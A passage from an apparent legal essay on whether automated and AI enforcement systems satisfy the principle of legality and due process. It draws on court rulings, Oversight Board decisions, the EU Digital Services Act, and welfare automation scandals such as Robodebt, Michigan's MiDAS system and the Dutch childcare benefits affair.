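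Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but saw no good reason why Congress should have to write more clearly to deport someone than to take away "a business license essential to his family's living". He wrote that civil laws now allow the state to confiscate homes, cancel professional licences and confine people indefinitely, and that these penalties are often harsher than those for minor crimes. He wrote this part only for himself, so it doesn't bind other courts. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* similarly criticises the 1982 decision for sorting laws by "blunt categorizations". The civil category, for example, can cover both a library fine and the loss of a livelihood.

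Gorsuch also explained why people need notice of the rule to make use of notice of the decision. A defendant has a right to know the accusation and to call witnesses, but neither right helps if the offence is so vague that he can't tell which witnesses might clear him. The sewing-machine seller likewise couldn't tell what evidence might clear her, and uploaded a passport instead of a receipt.

### Criteria that agencies kept to themselves

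Courts in vagueness cases assume that people can at least read the rule, but the rule in *Morton v. Ruiz* was in an internal manual that they couldn't read. The Ruizes, a Native American couple, lived in an Indian community a few miles from their reservation and applied for general assistance, a welfare benefit from the Bureau of Indian Affairs. The bureau's manual limited the benefit to people living on reservations, although the bureau had told Congress for years that it served people "on or near" them. When a senator asked in 1971 what "near" meant, the commissioner called it "very difficult to define", and the senator soon suggested distances ranging from 100 yards to ten miles.

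In 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled that the unpublished limit could not take away the couple's benefit. It accepted that if the bureau had only enough money to meaningfully support 10,000 of 20,000 eligible people, it could use a rational standard to leave some out. But the bureau had to make the standard generally known, so that officials applied it consistently and avoided even the appearance of arbitrary refusals. A federal statute also protects people from rules that an agency should have published but did not, unless those people actually knew about the rules. The bureau had also promised in its manual to publish eligibility requirements.

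Nobody had accused the Ruizes of wrongdoing. The court applied the duty to publish to a finding that they were ineligible, which the principle of legality in criminal law would not cover. A cut-off hidden in eligibility software looks much like the limit in the bureau's manual. But the court based the duty on administrative law and did not decide the constitutional arguments, so a legislature could presumably narrow it.

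Britain's leading case on secret criteria is the UK Supreme Court's *Walumba Lumba (Congo) 1 and 2 v Secretary of State* (2011). The government's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners who had served their sentences and were awaiting deportation. After bad publicity in April 2006, it secretly began to detain nearly all of them, and continued until September 2008. Officials told caseworkers to give detainees other reasons that appeared to fit the published policy. Walumba Lumba, who had served a sentence for wounding, spent almost 56 months in detention.

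The court held unanimously that the government could not lawfully apply an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one, and by six to three that doing so made the detention false imprisonment. An AI enforcer's operating criteria can contradict a published rule in the same way, and the case suggests that a public authority may not rely on those criteria if they are stricter than the rule.

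Law Gazette's *Damages* notes that the judges recognised no general rule that authorities must publish their policies. An authority must publish only what an affected person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations" before it decides. This duty is weaker than the principle of legality because an agency could satisfy it by revealing its criteria before the decision but after the act, when it is too late for the person to comply.

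Lumba and a second claimant each received £1. A majority reasoned that the government would lawfully have detained them anyway, so the secrecy had caused them no loss. The case therefore establishes a legal duty but doesn't show that fulfilling it would have changed anything for the two men. Courts don't usually examine whether such a duty improves decisions. In his lecture *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), Lord Justice Singh repeated his earlier view that public law is not normally concerned with the substance of public decisions.

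### Two formulas for disability care

In Arkansas, disabled people won a ruling about notice but then had to keep disputing their care. According to the legal database Midpage (2017), nurses had for about 17 years used their judgment to set each person's hours of home help, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued alleged that it cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

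Their lawsuit challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, seven recipients complained in January 2017 that the department had given too little detail about the method during the public rulemaking. A judge temporarily blocked the new system for them, and the state Supreme Court upheld the order because they were likely to win. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the algorithm, which set hours for about 8,000 people, until the department adopted it properly (Associated Press, 2018).

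The department responded the same week with an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, the Associated Press reported in June. The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in a dissent, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the department appeared to have got round Griffen's order by "running to the legislature".

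The state could not go back to relying on the nurses' judgment either. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, told the state that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Disabled people testified to legislators that the algorithm had left them with too little help, and two committees recommended rejecting it. The newspaper reported that a subcommittee cleared the rules anyway, although one of its chairmen said this was "not the system we want".

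Public rulemaking gave the recipients a hearing and some political influence, but it did not restore their hours of care. The court had not ruled on how many hours they needed. An agency can meet every publicity requirement and still adopt a formula that leaves people without enough care.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court in Idaho examined a budget tool that the state used to calculate how much Medicaid money adults with developmental disabilities could spend on care. When many budgets fell, the state at first refused to reveal the tool's formula, calling it a trade secret. In 2016 the court held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process, partly because its designers had built it on flawed data and had discarded many of the records. It ordered the state to test the tool regularly and give people a real way to challenge the results. Publishing the formula would not by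 itself have made the tool lawful, and the same is true of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that claimed debts from welfare recipients based on averaged income.

### Criteria fixed in advance

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas that stayed the same until somebody changed them, whereas a learning system may change its own formula. In June 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, considered this possibility in decision 2018-765 DC, on a data protection bill that let public authorities make more decisions by algorithm alone. Senators objected that authorities would be delegating their rule-making power to software, and that nobody could publish an algorithm's rules in advance if the algorithm wrote them itself.

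The court upheld the bill, reading it to allow only algorithms that apply rules and criteria the responsible authority has defined beforehand. The authority must understand the system well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. An authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also may not rely on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal protected secrets.

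The EU Court of Justice reached a similar position in June 2022, in case C-817/19. Under an EU directive, airlines give governments their passengers' booking data, and police units compare the data with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that this phrase rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that it may be impossible to work out why an opaque system flagged a passenger, which would weaken the required human check and the passenger's right to go to court. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers cleared at least five of every six people the system had flagged.

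Neither court banned all machine learning. An agency could train a model on old cases, freeze it, have an official approve it, and use that version until somebody approves the next. It could not let the criteria change in response to appeal results without such approval, as the invented marketplace did. A frozen model's criteria would be "pre-determined", but if nobody could explain them, the EU court's concern about opacity would still apply.

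The EU court accepted that criteria for screening passengers can be fixed in advance and still be secret. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, but the police need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake. This resembles Dan-Cohen's separation of conduct rules from decision rules, but with review by a judge.

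### Face scans and fraud scores

In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London held that South Wales Police had breached Ed Bridges's right to privacy by scanning his face, because the scans were not "in accordance with the law". Bridges had broken no rule. The police scanned him twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. The software compared passers-by with a watchlist and promptly deleted the data of anyone who didn't match.

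The published policies left too much to individual officers, who could choose where to use the cameras and could add almost anyone to the watchlist, including people they simply wanted intelligence about. The court also found that the police had not done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias, in part because the manufacturer kept its training data confidential. The court was demanding precision in the rules that governed the police's own conduct, which fits the second reason in *Grayned*. Clearer rules would have limited whom the police could look for, though they would have told Bridges little about how to behave.

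In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the legislation governing SyRI violated the right to privacy. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The law also did not require it to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough, and so did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life.

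The fear that people would game SyRI was not enough to justify near-total secrecy. The Dutch court could not check the government's assurance that the system was fairly simple. The EU court's approach to passenger screening avoids this problem because a judge can at least see the criteria.

### Explanations and source code

*Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (Hofmann and Pflücke, 2024) counts software that supports human decisions as automated decision-making, along with software that replaces them. This includes software that many authorities would say only advises the human who decides. The EU Court of Justice partly supported this view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

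In February 2025 the same court decided what people may learn about such a score (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the credit company claimed a trade secret, it had to submit the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

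The case concerned private companies, but EU data protection law gives people the same right to notice of the decision against most public authorities.

Spain's Supreme Court came closer to requiring authorities to publish the operating criteria themselves. The case concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a transparency foundation, found that BOSCO turned down people who met the legal conditions, and asked for its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code, reasoning that citizens need to be able to check the programs through which the state applies its rules.

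Source code is most informative when programmers have written the decision criteria into it, as they did with BOSCO. An outsider can then compare the code with the regulations and find any line that causes eligible people to be refused. The code of a machine-learning model would reveal much less, because most of the model's criteria come from its training examples.

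## Rules and rulings on bans by online platforms

A platform ban isn't a criminal penalty under the European Court's test, but it often stops a person from speaking in public, and human rights law has a separate test for restrictions on speech. Article 19(3) of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a restriction only if it is "provided by law" and necessary for a listed aim, such as protecting other people's rights. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that such a law must be accessible to the public, must allow people to adjust their conduct to it, and may not give officials unlimited discretion. These conditions come close to the classic principle of legality, and they apply whether or not the restriction is a punishment.

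### A test for states, applied to companies

The covenant binds states, and a company can't pass a law. The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do give companies a responsibility to respect human rights. But they are not a treaty, so a banned user can't sue under them.

In a 2018 report, David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged platforms to base their content rules on human rights law. He judged those rules by the standard of legality, as if they were statutes, and found that they were routinely too unclear for users to predict which posts would break them, especially on extremism and hate speech. He also asked platforms to publish a kind of case law showing how they had applied their rules, which the invented marketplace never did.

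Meta set up the Oversight Board, an outside panel that began taking cases in 2020, and agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. The Board applies the test by asking whether Meta's rule was clear and accessible (legality), whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the restriction was necessary and proportionate. In January 2021 it overturned the removal of a French post about a supposed COVID-19 cure, partly because it found that Facebook's rule on harmful misinformation was "inappropriately vague" and that users had to piece it together from several web pages.

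Because the test protects speech, it covers only some of what AI enforcers do. The seller of sewing machines might argue that her listings were commercial speech, but her complaint about the £3,100 is about property, which Article 19 doesn't cover.

### Donald Trump's indefinite suspension

On January 7, 2021, the day after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook (as Meta was then called) suspended President Donald Trump from Facebook and Instagram indefinitely. Two weeks later, it asked the Oversight Board whether the suspension was right. The Board found that two of his posts during the riot, which included the words "We love you. You're very special", severely violated the company's rules (Oversight Board, 2021). Facebook had found five earlier violations on his page but had never sanctioned the account.

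In its ruling that May, the Board agreed that Facebook was right to restrict Trump's accounts on January 7, but it rejected the indefinite suspension. Facebook's usual penalties were removing a post, suspending an account for a fixed time, and disabling an account permanently. Its published policies did not mention indefinite suspension, and it had no criteria for deciding when Trump could return. The Board called the penalty "indeterminate and standardless" and gave Facebook six months to replace it.

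The ruling concerned the second half of the Latin maxim, no *punishment* without law. Trump had broken a rule that was public when he posted, but the Oversight Board objected to the penalty because Facebook's rules did not provide for it.

Facebook responded in June 2021 with a new scale of suspensions for public figures during civil unrest, from one month to two years, and suspended Trump for the full two years. It wrote the scale after the act it was punishing, but its published penalties already included permanently disabling accounts, so two years did not exceed the earlier maximum. That would satisfy the undemanding international standard on penalties that Kreß describes.

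### A permanent ban for threats against a journalist

The Board waited another five years to rule on a permanent ban. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on June 4, concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that Meta had disabled in 2025. Meta itself referred the case, along with five posts that its *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) dates to between December 2024 and July 2025.

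Two of the posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. A fourth directed an anti-gay slur at politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for them to be deported because of their supposed religion.

The journalist got a proper review only because she knew people who worked at Meta. The first time they escalated her complaint, reviewers removed the "whore" post but missed the threats. The second time, reviewers found the threats and permanently disabled the account. The account had many strikes, Meta's term for recorded violations, but not quite enough for Meta to disable it automatically.

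The Oversight Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. Meta's rule against threats of serious violence expressly covered images, and Meta warned in the same policy that it disables accounts that pose a genuine risk of physical harm. The account holder therefore had notice of both the offence and the penalty, and the Board found the rule clear enough, as applied to his posts, to satisfy legality. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the shop that sold roach clips.

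Meta had picked an easy case. Few people would defend the bullseye posts, so the result gives little idea of how the Board would treat a ban for a mild or disputed breach. Staff made the final decision to disable the account, so the Board wasn't reviewing an automatic ban. The Board's criticisms of the wider system are more useful here, because that system includes automatic bans.

### Five strikes or ten

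Meta disables accounts in two ways. Under the strikes system, penalties grow as violations add up, and Meta disables an account that reaches a certain number of ordinary or severe strikes. For "egregious" violations, Meta can disable an account after a single post, which the Board calls "one and done". The rules are spread across the Account Integrity policy and three other pages on Meta's website, and even a user who reads them all will find the two systems hard to tell apart. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision*, Board member Michael McConnell singles out the unclear difference between a "severe" violation and an "egregious" one. A severe violation leads to a strike and an egregious one to a permanent ban, though the two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English.

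Two of the pages also contradicted each other. Meta wrote on one that users might be blocked from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and on the other that this penalty began at ten. A user with six strikes who read both pages could not have known whether another post might get them blocked for 30 days. Both thresholds were public, so publishing rules is not enough if the rules conflict. A court that applied lenity would presumably resolve the conflict in the user's favor and apply the higher threshold.

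Instagram users had even less information, because the lesser penalties that Meta published applied only to Facebook. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends Instagram accounts for breaking its policies. It only blocks them from broadcasting live, for longer periods after repeated violations. It had restricted this account ten times, including seven times for 30 days, but the account holder could still post throughout. Live broadcasting is available only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and many of those never use it. A person with a smaller account might go from a warning to a permanent ban without noticing any penalty in between. The Board suggested making accounts read-only for a fixed time instead.

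The Board's last complaint about clarity concerned the egregious cases, in which Meta's staff decide whether to disable an account as well as remove a post. Under Meta's guidance, they consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board called these factors "extremely broad and open-ended" and warned that different reviewers could reach very different results. Almost everything a person does on Instagram is user behaviour, so the phrase gives reviewers little help in deciding.

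### Prescription and discretion

The Board recommended a more detailed framework that still left room for context, and thought Meta should tell the public about it. It wrote that overly prescriptive rules can lead reviewers into "robotic analysis" that misses signs of danger, while too much discretion can let two reviewers look at the same facts and reach results that nobody could justify.

The flexibility that defenders of vague standards value did not protect the journalist. Reviewers with wide discretion looked at the account and missed two pictures of a woman with a target on her face. The Board thought the lack of specific guidance might explain the failure. Carelessness would explain it equally well, but the Board's explanation suggests that precise criteria can help victims of abuse as well as the people accused of it.

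Context came up again that autumn, after Meta wrongly removed the Instagram account of "No Kings", a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. In a statement on October 20, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) called on Meta to make its automated tools take language, nuance and political context into account. This could make an AI enforcer harder to predict, because no published rule can list every context. That danger is much smaller if context can only excuse a post, as in Dan-Cohen's example of a hidden but lenient rule. A model could then spare a post because it is satire, but could not sanction an innocent-looking one for a hidden threat.

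### Principles for rules, reasons and appeals

The June decision ends with principles for all social media companies, and those on rules are requirements of legality in the strict sense. A company should explain which violations bring graduated penalties and which bring an immediate ban. It should also publish the thresholds at which penalties rise and the factors its staff consider before disabling an account. If penalties differ between two of its platforms, it should explain how. These principles cover sanctions as thoroughly as offences. They do not include non-retroactivity, so a company could follow all of them and still apply a new threshold to old strikes.

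The principles on reasons and appeals concern due process. Under them, users should learn promptly, in a language they understand, which rule they broke, what the sanction is and how to appeal. They should also learn what part automation played and whether a government requested the review. They should still be able to see all this after losing the account, and to give written reasons when they appeal. The Board added that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same inputs through the same automated process, and it wanted human reviewers to have priority in borderline cases.

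More than 750 people and groups submitted valid comments on the case. Most were users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others had lost accounts after strangers took them over, or had their appeals rejected within moments. In one comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, Levi Beers asked Meta to keep records of whether a model triggered each ban and whether a human reviewed it.

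People with grievances are the most likely to write in, so the comments can't show how often Meta bans people by mistake. They do show that these users lacked due process, which matters more than legality when someone is wrongly banned under a clear rule. Everyone knows that platforms forbid child abuse images, so a clearer rule would not have helped a person whom Meta falsely accused of posting them. That person needed to know which image had triggered the ban and to have someone look at it.

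### Meta's response

The Board made no formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* and the digital rights group SMEX nevertheless described its advice as recommendations. Meta doesn't have to adopt formal recommendations, but the Oversight Board notes that it must respond to them within 60 days. The June principles set no such deadline. Meta had responded to 326 formal recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's (2026) *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, written for Meta.

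Correcting the strike thresholds would have been the easiest improvement, since it required changing one number. In late July 2026, seven weeks after the decision, Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025) still listed the five-strike threshold and a revision date from the previous summer.

Meta had also announced in March that AI would judge more accounts and handle more of the appeals. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. A Meta spokesman said that older tools had made the bans the newspaper asked about and that the new ones make fewer mistakes. Even if they do, someone they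 wrongly ban could still have no human to appeal to.

Meta also introduced an AI assistant that can explain to users why the company removed their content. The Board thought such assistants might make the rules easier to understand if their answers match the written policies. Otherwise Meta would be adding another version of the rule to those that already conflict, and a user who relied on the assistant's answer might break the rule that Meta actually enforces.

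McConnell wrote in June that the Board still had no mandate to accept account cases from users, so it depended on Meta's cooperation. A second account case followed on December 2. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and leaders of a Romanian fascist movement in its profile picture. The account had posted nothing else. After two users reported it, a human reviewer found a violation and Meta permanently disabled the account. Meta said it would have removed the same photograph from an ordinary post, but that a profile picture also shows what an account is for. The distinction is sensible, but whether it meets the principle of legality depends on whether a user could have learned from the published rules that using a picture as a profile picture, rather than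 in a post, can lead to losing the account and not just the picture.

### A hearing before the block

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already ruled on platform bans under contract law, so Facebook had to comply. On July 29, 2021, the court decided two cases, III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20, brought by users whose posts Facebook had deleted as hate speech in 2018 and whose accounts it had temporarily blocked.

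The court accepted that Facebook could ban more than the criminal law does, as long as its standards were objective and verifiable, and that it could enforce them by deleting posts and blocking accounts. But its terms also had to commit it to a fair procedure. Facebook had to tell users about a deleted post, at least afterwards. Before blocking an account, it had to tell the user that it intended to do so and why, let the user reply, and then decide again. The court allowed exceptions only in narrow cases that the terms would have to define. Facebook's terms did not commit it to such a procedure, so the court held the clauses on deletion and blocking void and ordered the posts restored.

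The "objective and verifiable" standard is a requirement of legality, though the users won on due process. Because the clauses were void, Facebook had no right to delete the posts under them, even if the posts were hate speech by Facebook's own definition. That remedy was stronger than the one in the British detention case, where the government had to pay each claimant £1 over its secret policy.

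A hearing beforehand would have helped the seller of sewing machines. If the marketplace had told her what it suspected, she could have sent the school's receipt on Monday morning and kept trading. But a real fraudster would use the same warning to empty the account. To prevent this, the marketplace could hold payouts for a few days while the seller answers, and describe this exception in its terms.

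### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, made much of this binding across the EU. Five of its articles matter most for bans.

| Article | What the platform must do | Type of protection |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Set out its restrictions on users' content in its terms, in clear and unambiguous language | Legality |
| 17 | Give a user specific reasons for a restriction | Due process |
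| 20 | Handle complaints free of charge, for at least six months after the decision | Due process |
| 21 | Cooperate with certified outside bodies that settle disputes | Due process |
| 23 | Warn, then suspend, users who often post manifestly illegal content, under a published policy | Both |

Article 14 comes closest to the classic principle. A platform's terms must cover its moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making, and it must tell users about significant changes. It must also apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. However, the article more clearly requires plain language than precise rules. A court could reasonably hold that "We may restrict any account that shows suspicious activity" is not "unambiguous", but a platform could answer that the wording is clear and only its application is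 uncertain. Article 14 does not require the platform to publish its thresholds for restricting accounts.

Article 17 requires the statement of reasons to give the facts the platform relied on, the term the user broke and why the content broke it, whether the platform used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The user must receive it by the time the restriction begins, whereas the German court required earlier notice for blocks. An email that only repeats "suspicious activity" would not meet these requirements.

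The marketplace might argue that the test doesn't apply, since Articles 14 and 17 concern restrictions based on information that users provide, such as posts and listings. Nothing in the seller's listings had led it to lock her account. A 2019 EU regulation protects business users more directly. It requires platforms to state in their terms the grounds for suspending a seller, voids terms that don't comply, and restricts retroactive changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, largely because newer laws overlap with it.

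Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform may not decide them by automated means alone. On its face, this rules out the appeal to a bot that Hanson described, at least for users in the EU. A user who loses can take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21, usually at no charge or for a small fee. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but does not have to accept its decision.

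Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies the principle of legality to penalties. A platform must explain in its terms, clearly and in detail, how it handles people who repeatedly post manifestly illegal content. It must give examples of the facts it considers and of what determines the length of a suspension. It must also judge each case on the number and share of illegal posts, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. Article 23 doesn't cover people who break only a platform's own rules, which forbid a great deal that is legal. If it did, Instagram's unpublished penalties would be hard to defend in Europe.

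The Digital Services Act also affects what platforms disclose about bans in general. After the Trump case, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook report how many accounts it restricts and why, broken down by country. Meta now treats that recommendation as complete, though only partly implemented, and points to the reports it publishes under the Act. Those reports cover only EU member states, so users elsewhere still lack the breakdown the Board wanted for everyone.

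### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had breached the Act, partly because users who appealed apparently couldn't explain their disagreement or attach evidence. The Board's June principles also include an appeal in which the user can give reasons. In November 2025 Irish regulators opened an investigation into the complaint system of X, formerly Twitter, over users who couldn't appeal when X refused to remove a post they wanted taken down.

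In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. Early in 2026 it opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok and issued preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. None of these cases was about whether users could understand in advance what would get them banned. This may be because regulators can prove that an appeal form is missing more easily than that a rule is too vague, and because systemic risks affect more people than any one ban.

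Individual users can also go to court, and one obtained a ruling on a vague term. Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology lawyer, sued X for automatically making his account harder to find in searches after he shared an article about EU plans to detect child abuse material. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to give him proper reasons. X also relied on a clause that let it limit access to its service at any time. The court refused to apply the clause because it was unfair to consumers under a 1993 EU directive on contract terms.

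## Case reports: benefits stopped or reclaimed by automated systems

Public inquiries, audits and class actions have examined in detail what happened when welfare agencies let software stop people's benefits or demand money back. Their findings often cover how the software worked and how often it was wrong, so one can ask whether the principle of legality would have prevented the harm. Most of the systems were simple programs that matched records or did arithmetic, with little use of machine learning.

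### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began to pursue people for supposed overpayments dating back to the financial year 2010–11. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The department divided the year's income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department could claim that it had overpaid them.

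Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, loses her job, and earns nothing in the second half. She claims benefits only in the second half, and correctly reports that she has no income. Averaging turns her earnings into

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight,

although she really earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. To see how large her debt could be, take some invented round figures: the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. On her real income, she was due the full A$500. On an income of A$1,000, she would have lost half of A$900, or A$450. For her 13 fortnights on benefits, the department would claim

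450 × 13 = A$5,850.

She owes nothing, and every figure she reported was true.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that income averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed the scheme for the commission, wrote in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students were especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

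Australia's Robodebt scheme ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, The New Daily reported in 2023. The Robodebt Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

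Robodebt's main failure was that it had no legal authority. Its operating criteria contradicted the published rule, which was sound, much as the British government's secret detention policy contradicted its public one. Officials had reason to know about the legal problem from the start. According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, the Department of Social Services repeatedly raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015. The later cabinet proposal did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the commission found the proposal misleading.

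The principle of legality therefore already prohibited the scheme, but nobody made the department comply. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but each decision cleared only one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Douek sees this weakness in reviewing decisions one at a time. The scheme ended only after a challenge in the Federal Court in 2019.

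The government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants (The New Daily, 2026), an average of A$3,800 each. The newspaper put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the scheme had wrongly collected. The first of the new payments should arrive before the end of 2026, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

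### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, rather than of owing money as under Robodebt. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases, and it also reviewed six years of earlier claims. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later admitted that nobody had checked the system's results and that large fines and penalties had been added automatically. The state also seized people's pay and tax refunds.

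The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015, with an error rate of 93 per cent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explains that this rate applies only to findings that no human had reviewed. The agency's final review covered 62,784 cases and reversed 85 per cent of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The two rates cover different sets of cases, but in both sets most of the accused had done nothing wrong.

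The rule against fraud was clear. Fraud means deliberate deception, and people know that they mustn't lie to get benefits. The problem was that the agency lacked proof, since a mismatch between two records doesn't show what anybody intended. The agency did reverse its findings when someone checked whether the claimant had committed fraud, which suggests that the rule had stayed the same and MiDAS was very bad at detecting breaches of it. If MiDAS had in effect created a new offence of having inconsistent records, that would have been a failure of legality.

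The remedy was slow. The agency announced US$20.8 million in refunds in 2017, but the state's Supreme Court did not rule until 2022 that the people who had sued in 2015 could claim compensation. The state then settled for US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) called the settlement fair compensation for people "falsely accused by their government", although Michigan Public (2022) noted that not everyone wrongly accused could claim.

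### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Between 2004 and 2019 it stopped parents' allowances and made them repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Marriages broke up, families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children into care.

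*Unprecedented injustice*, the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, calls the repayment policy "all or nothing". Suppose a parent received a €9,000 allowance for a year and couldn't account for €300 of her childcare costs. Under this policy, she owed the full €9,000. If the office had reduced her allowance in proportion to the missing amount, as it later agreed to do, she would have owed roughly €300.

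The all-or-nothing rule was cruel, but it was clear. Even if the office had printed it on every application form, parents who lost a receipt would still have gone bankrupt. A rule can satisfy the principle of legality and still impose a burden far out of proportion to the mistake. The requirement of proportionality, which human rights courts apply separately, would have helped these parents more.

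The accusation of fraud was much less precise. The tax office's label, "malice/gross negligence", combined two very different kinds of conduct. A parent who invents a childminder acts with malice, while one who misreads a form may be careless at most. Courthouse News reports that the parliamentary inquiry found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could start a fraud investigation. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, told a second inquiry that year that the government used the word "fraud" for anyone who made a misstep.

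A definition that distinguished between lying, carelessness and honest error would have given parents grounds to contest accusations and officials a reason to stop. Following the principle of legality would therefore have prevented part of the harm, probably the false accusations more than the crushing repayments.

The tax office used an algorithm to pick out risky applications, which makes this the closest of these cases to machine learning. But people set the all-or-nothing policy and decided what counted as gross negligence. A more accurate model would still have sent parents with small errors into the same process.

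The compensation scheme has also had trouble telling victims from other parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each received €30,000 or more, so the total is at least €600 million. Officials had warned about the payments. Poor definitions may be partly to blame, since it is hard to tell who was wrongly treated as a fraudster if nobody defined the term.

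### Child benefit and flight records

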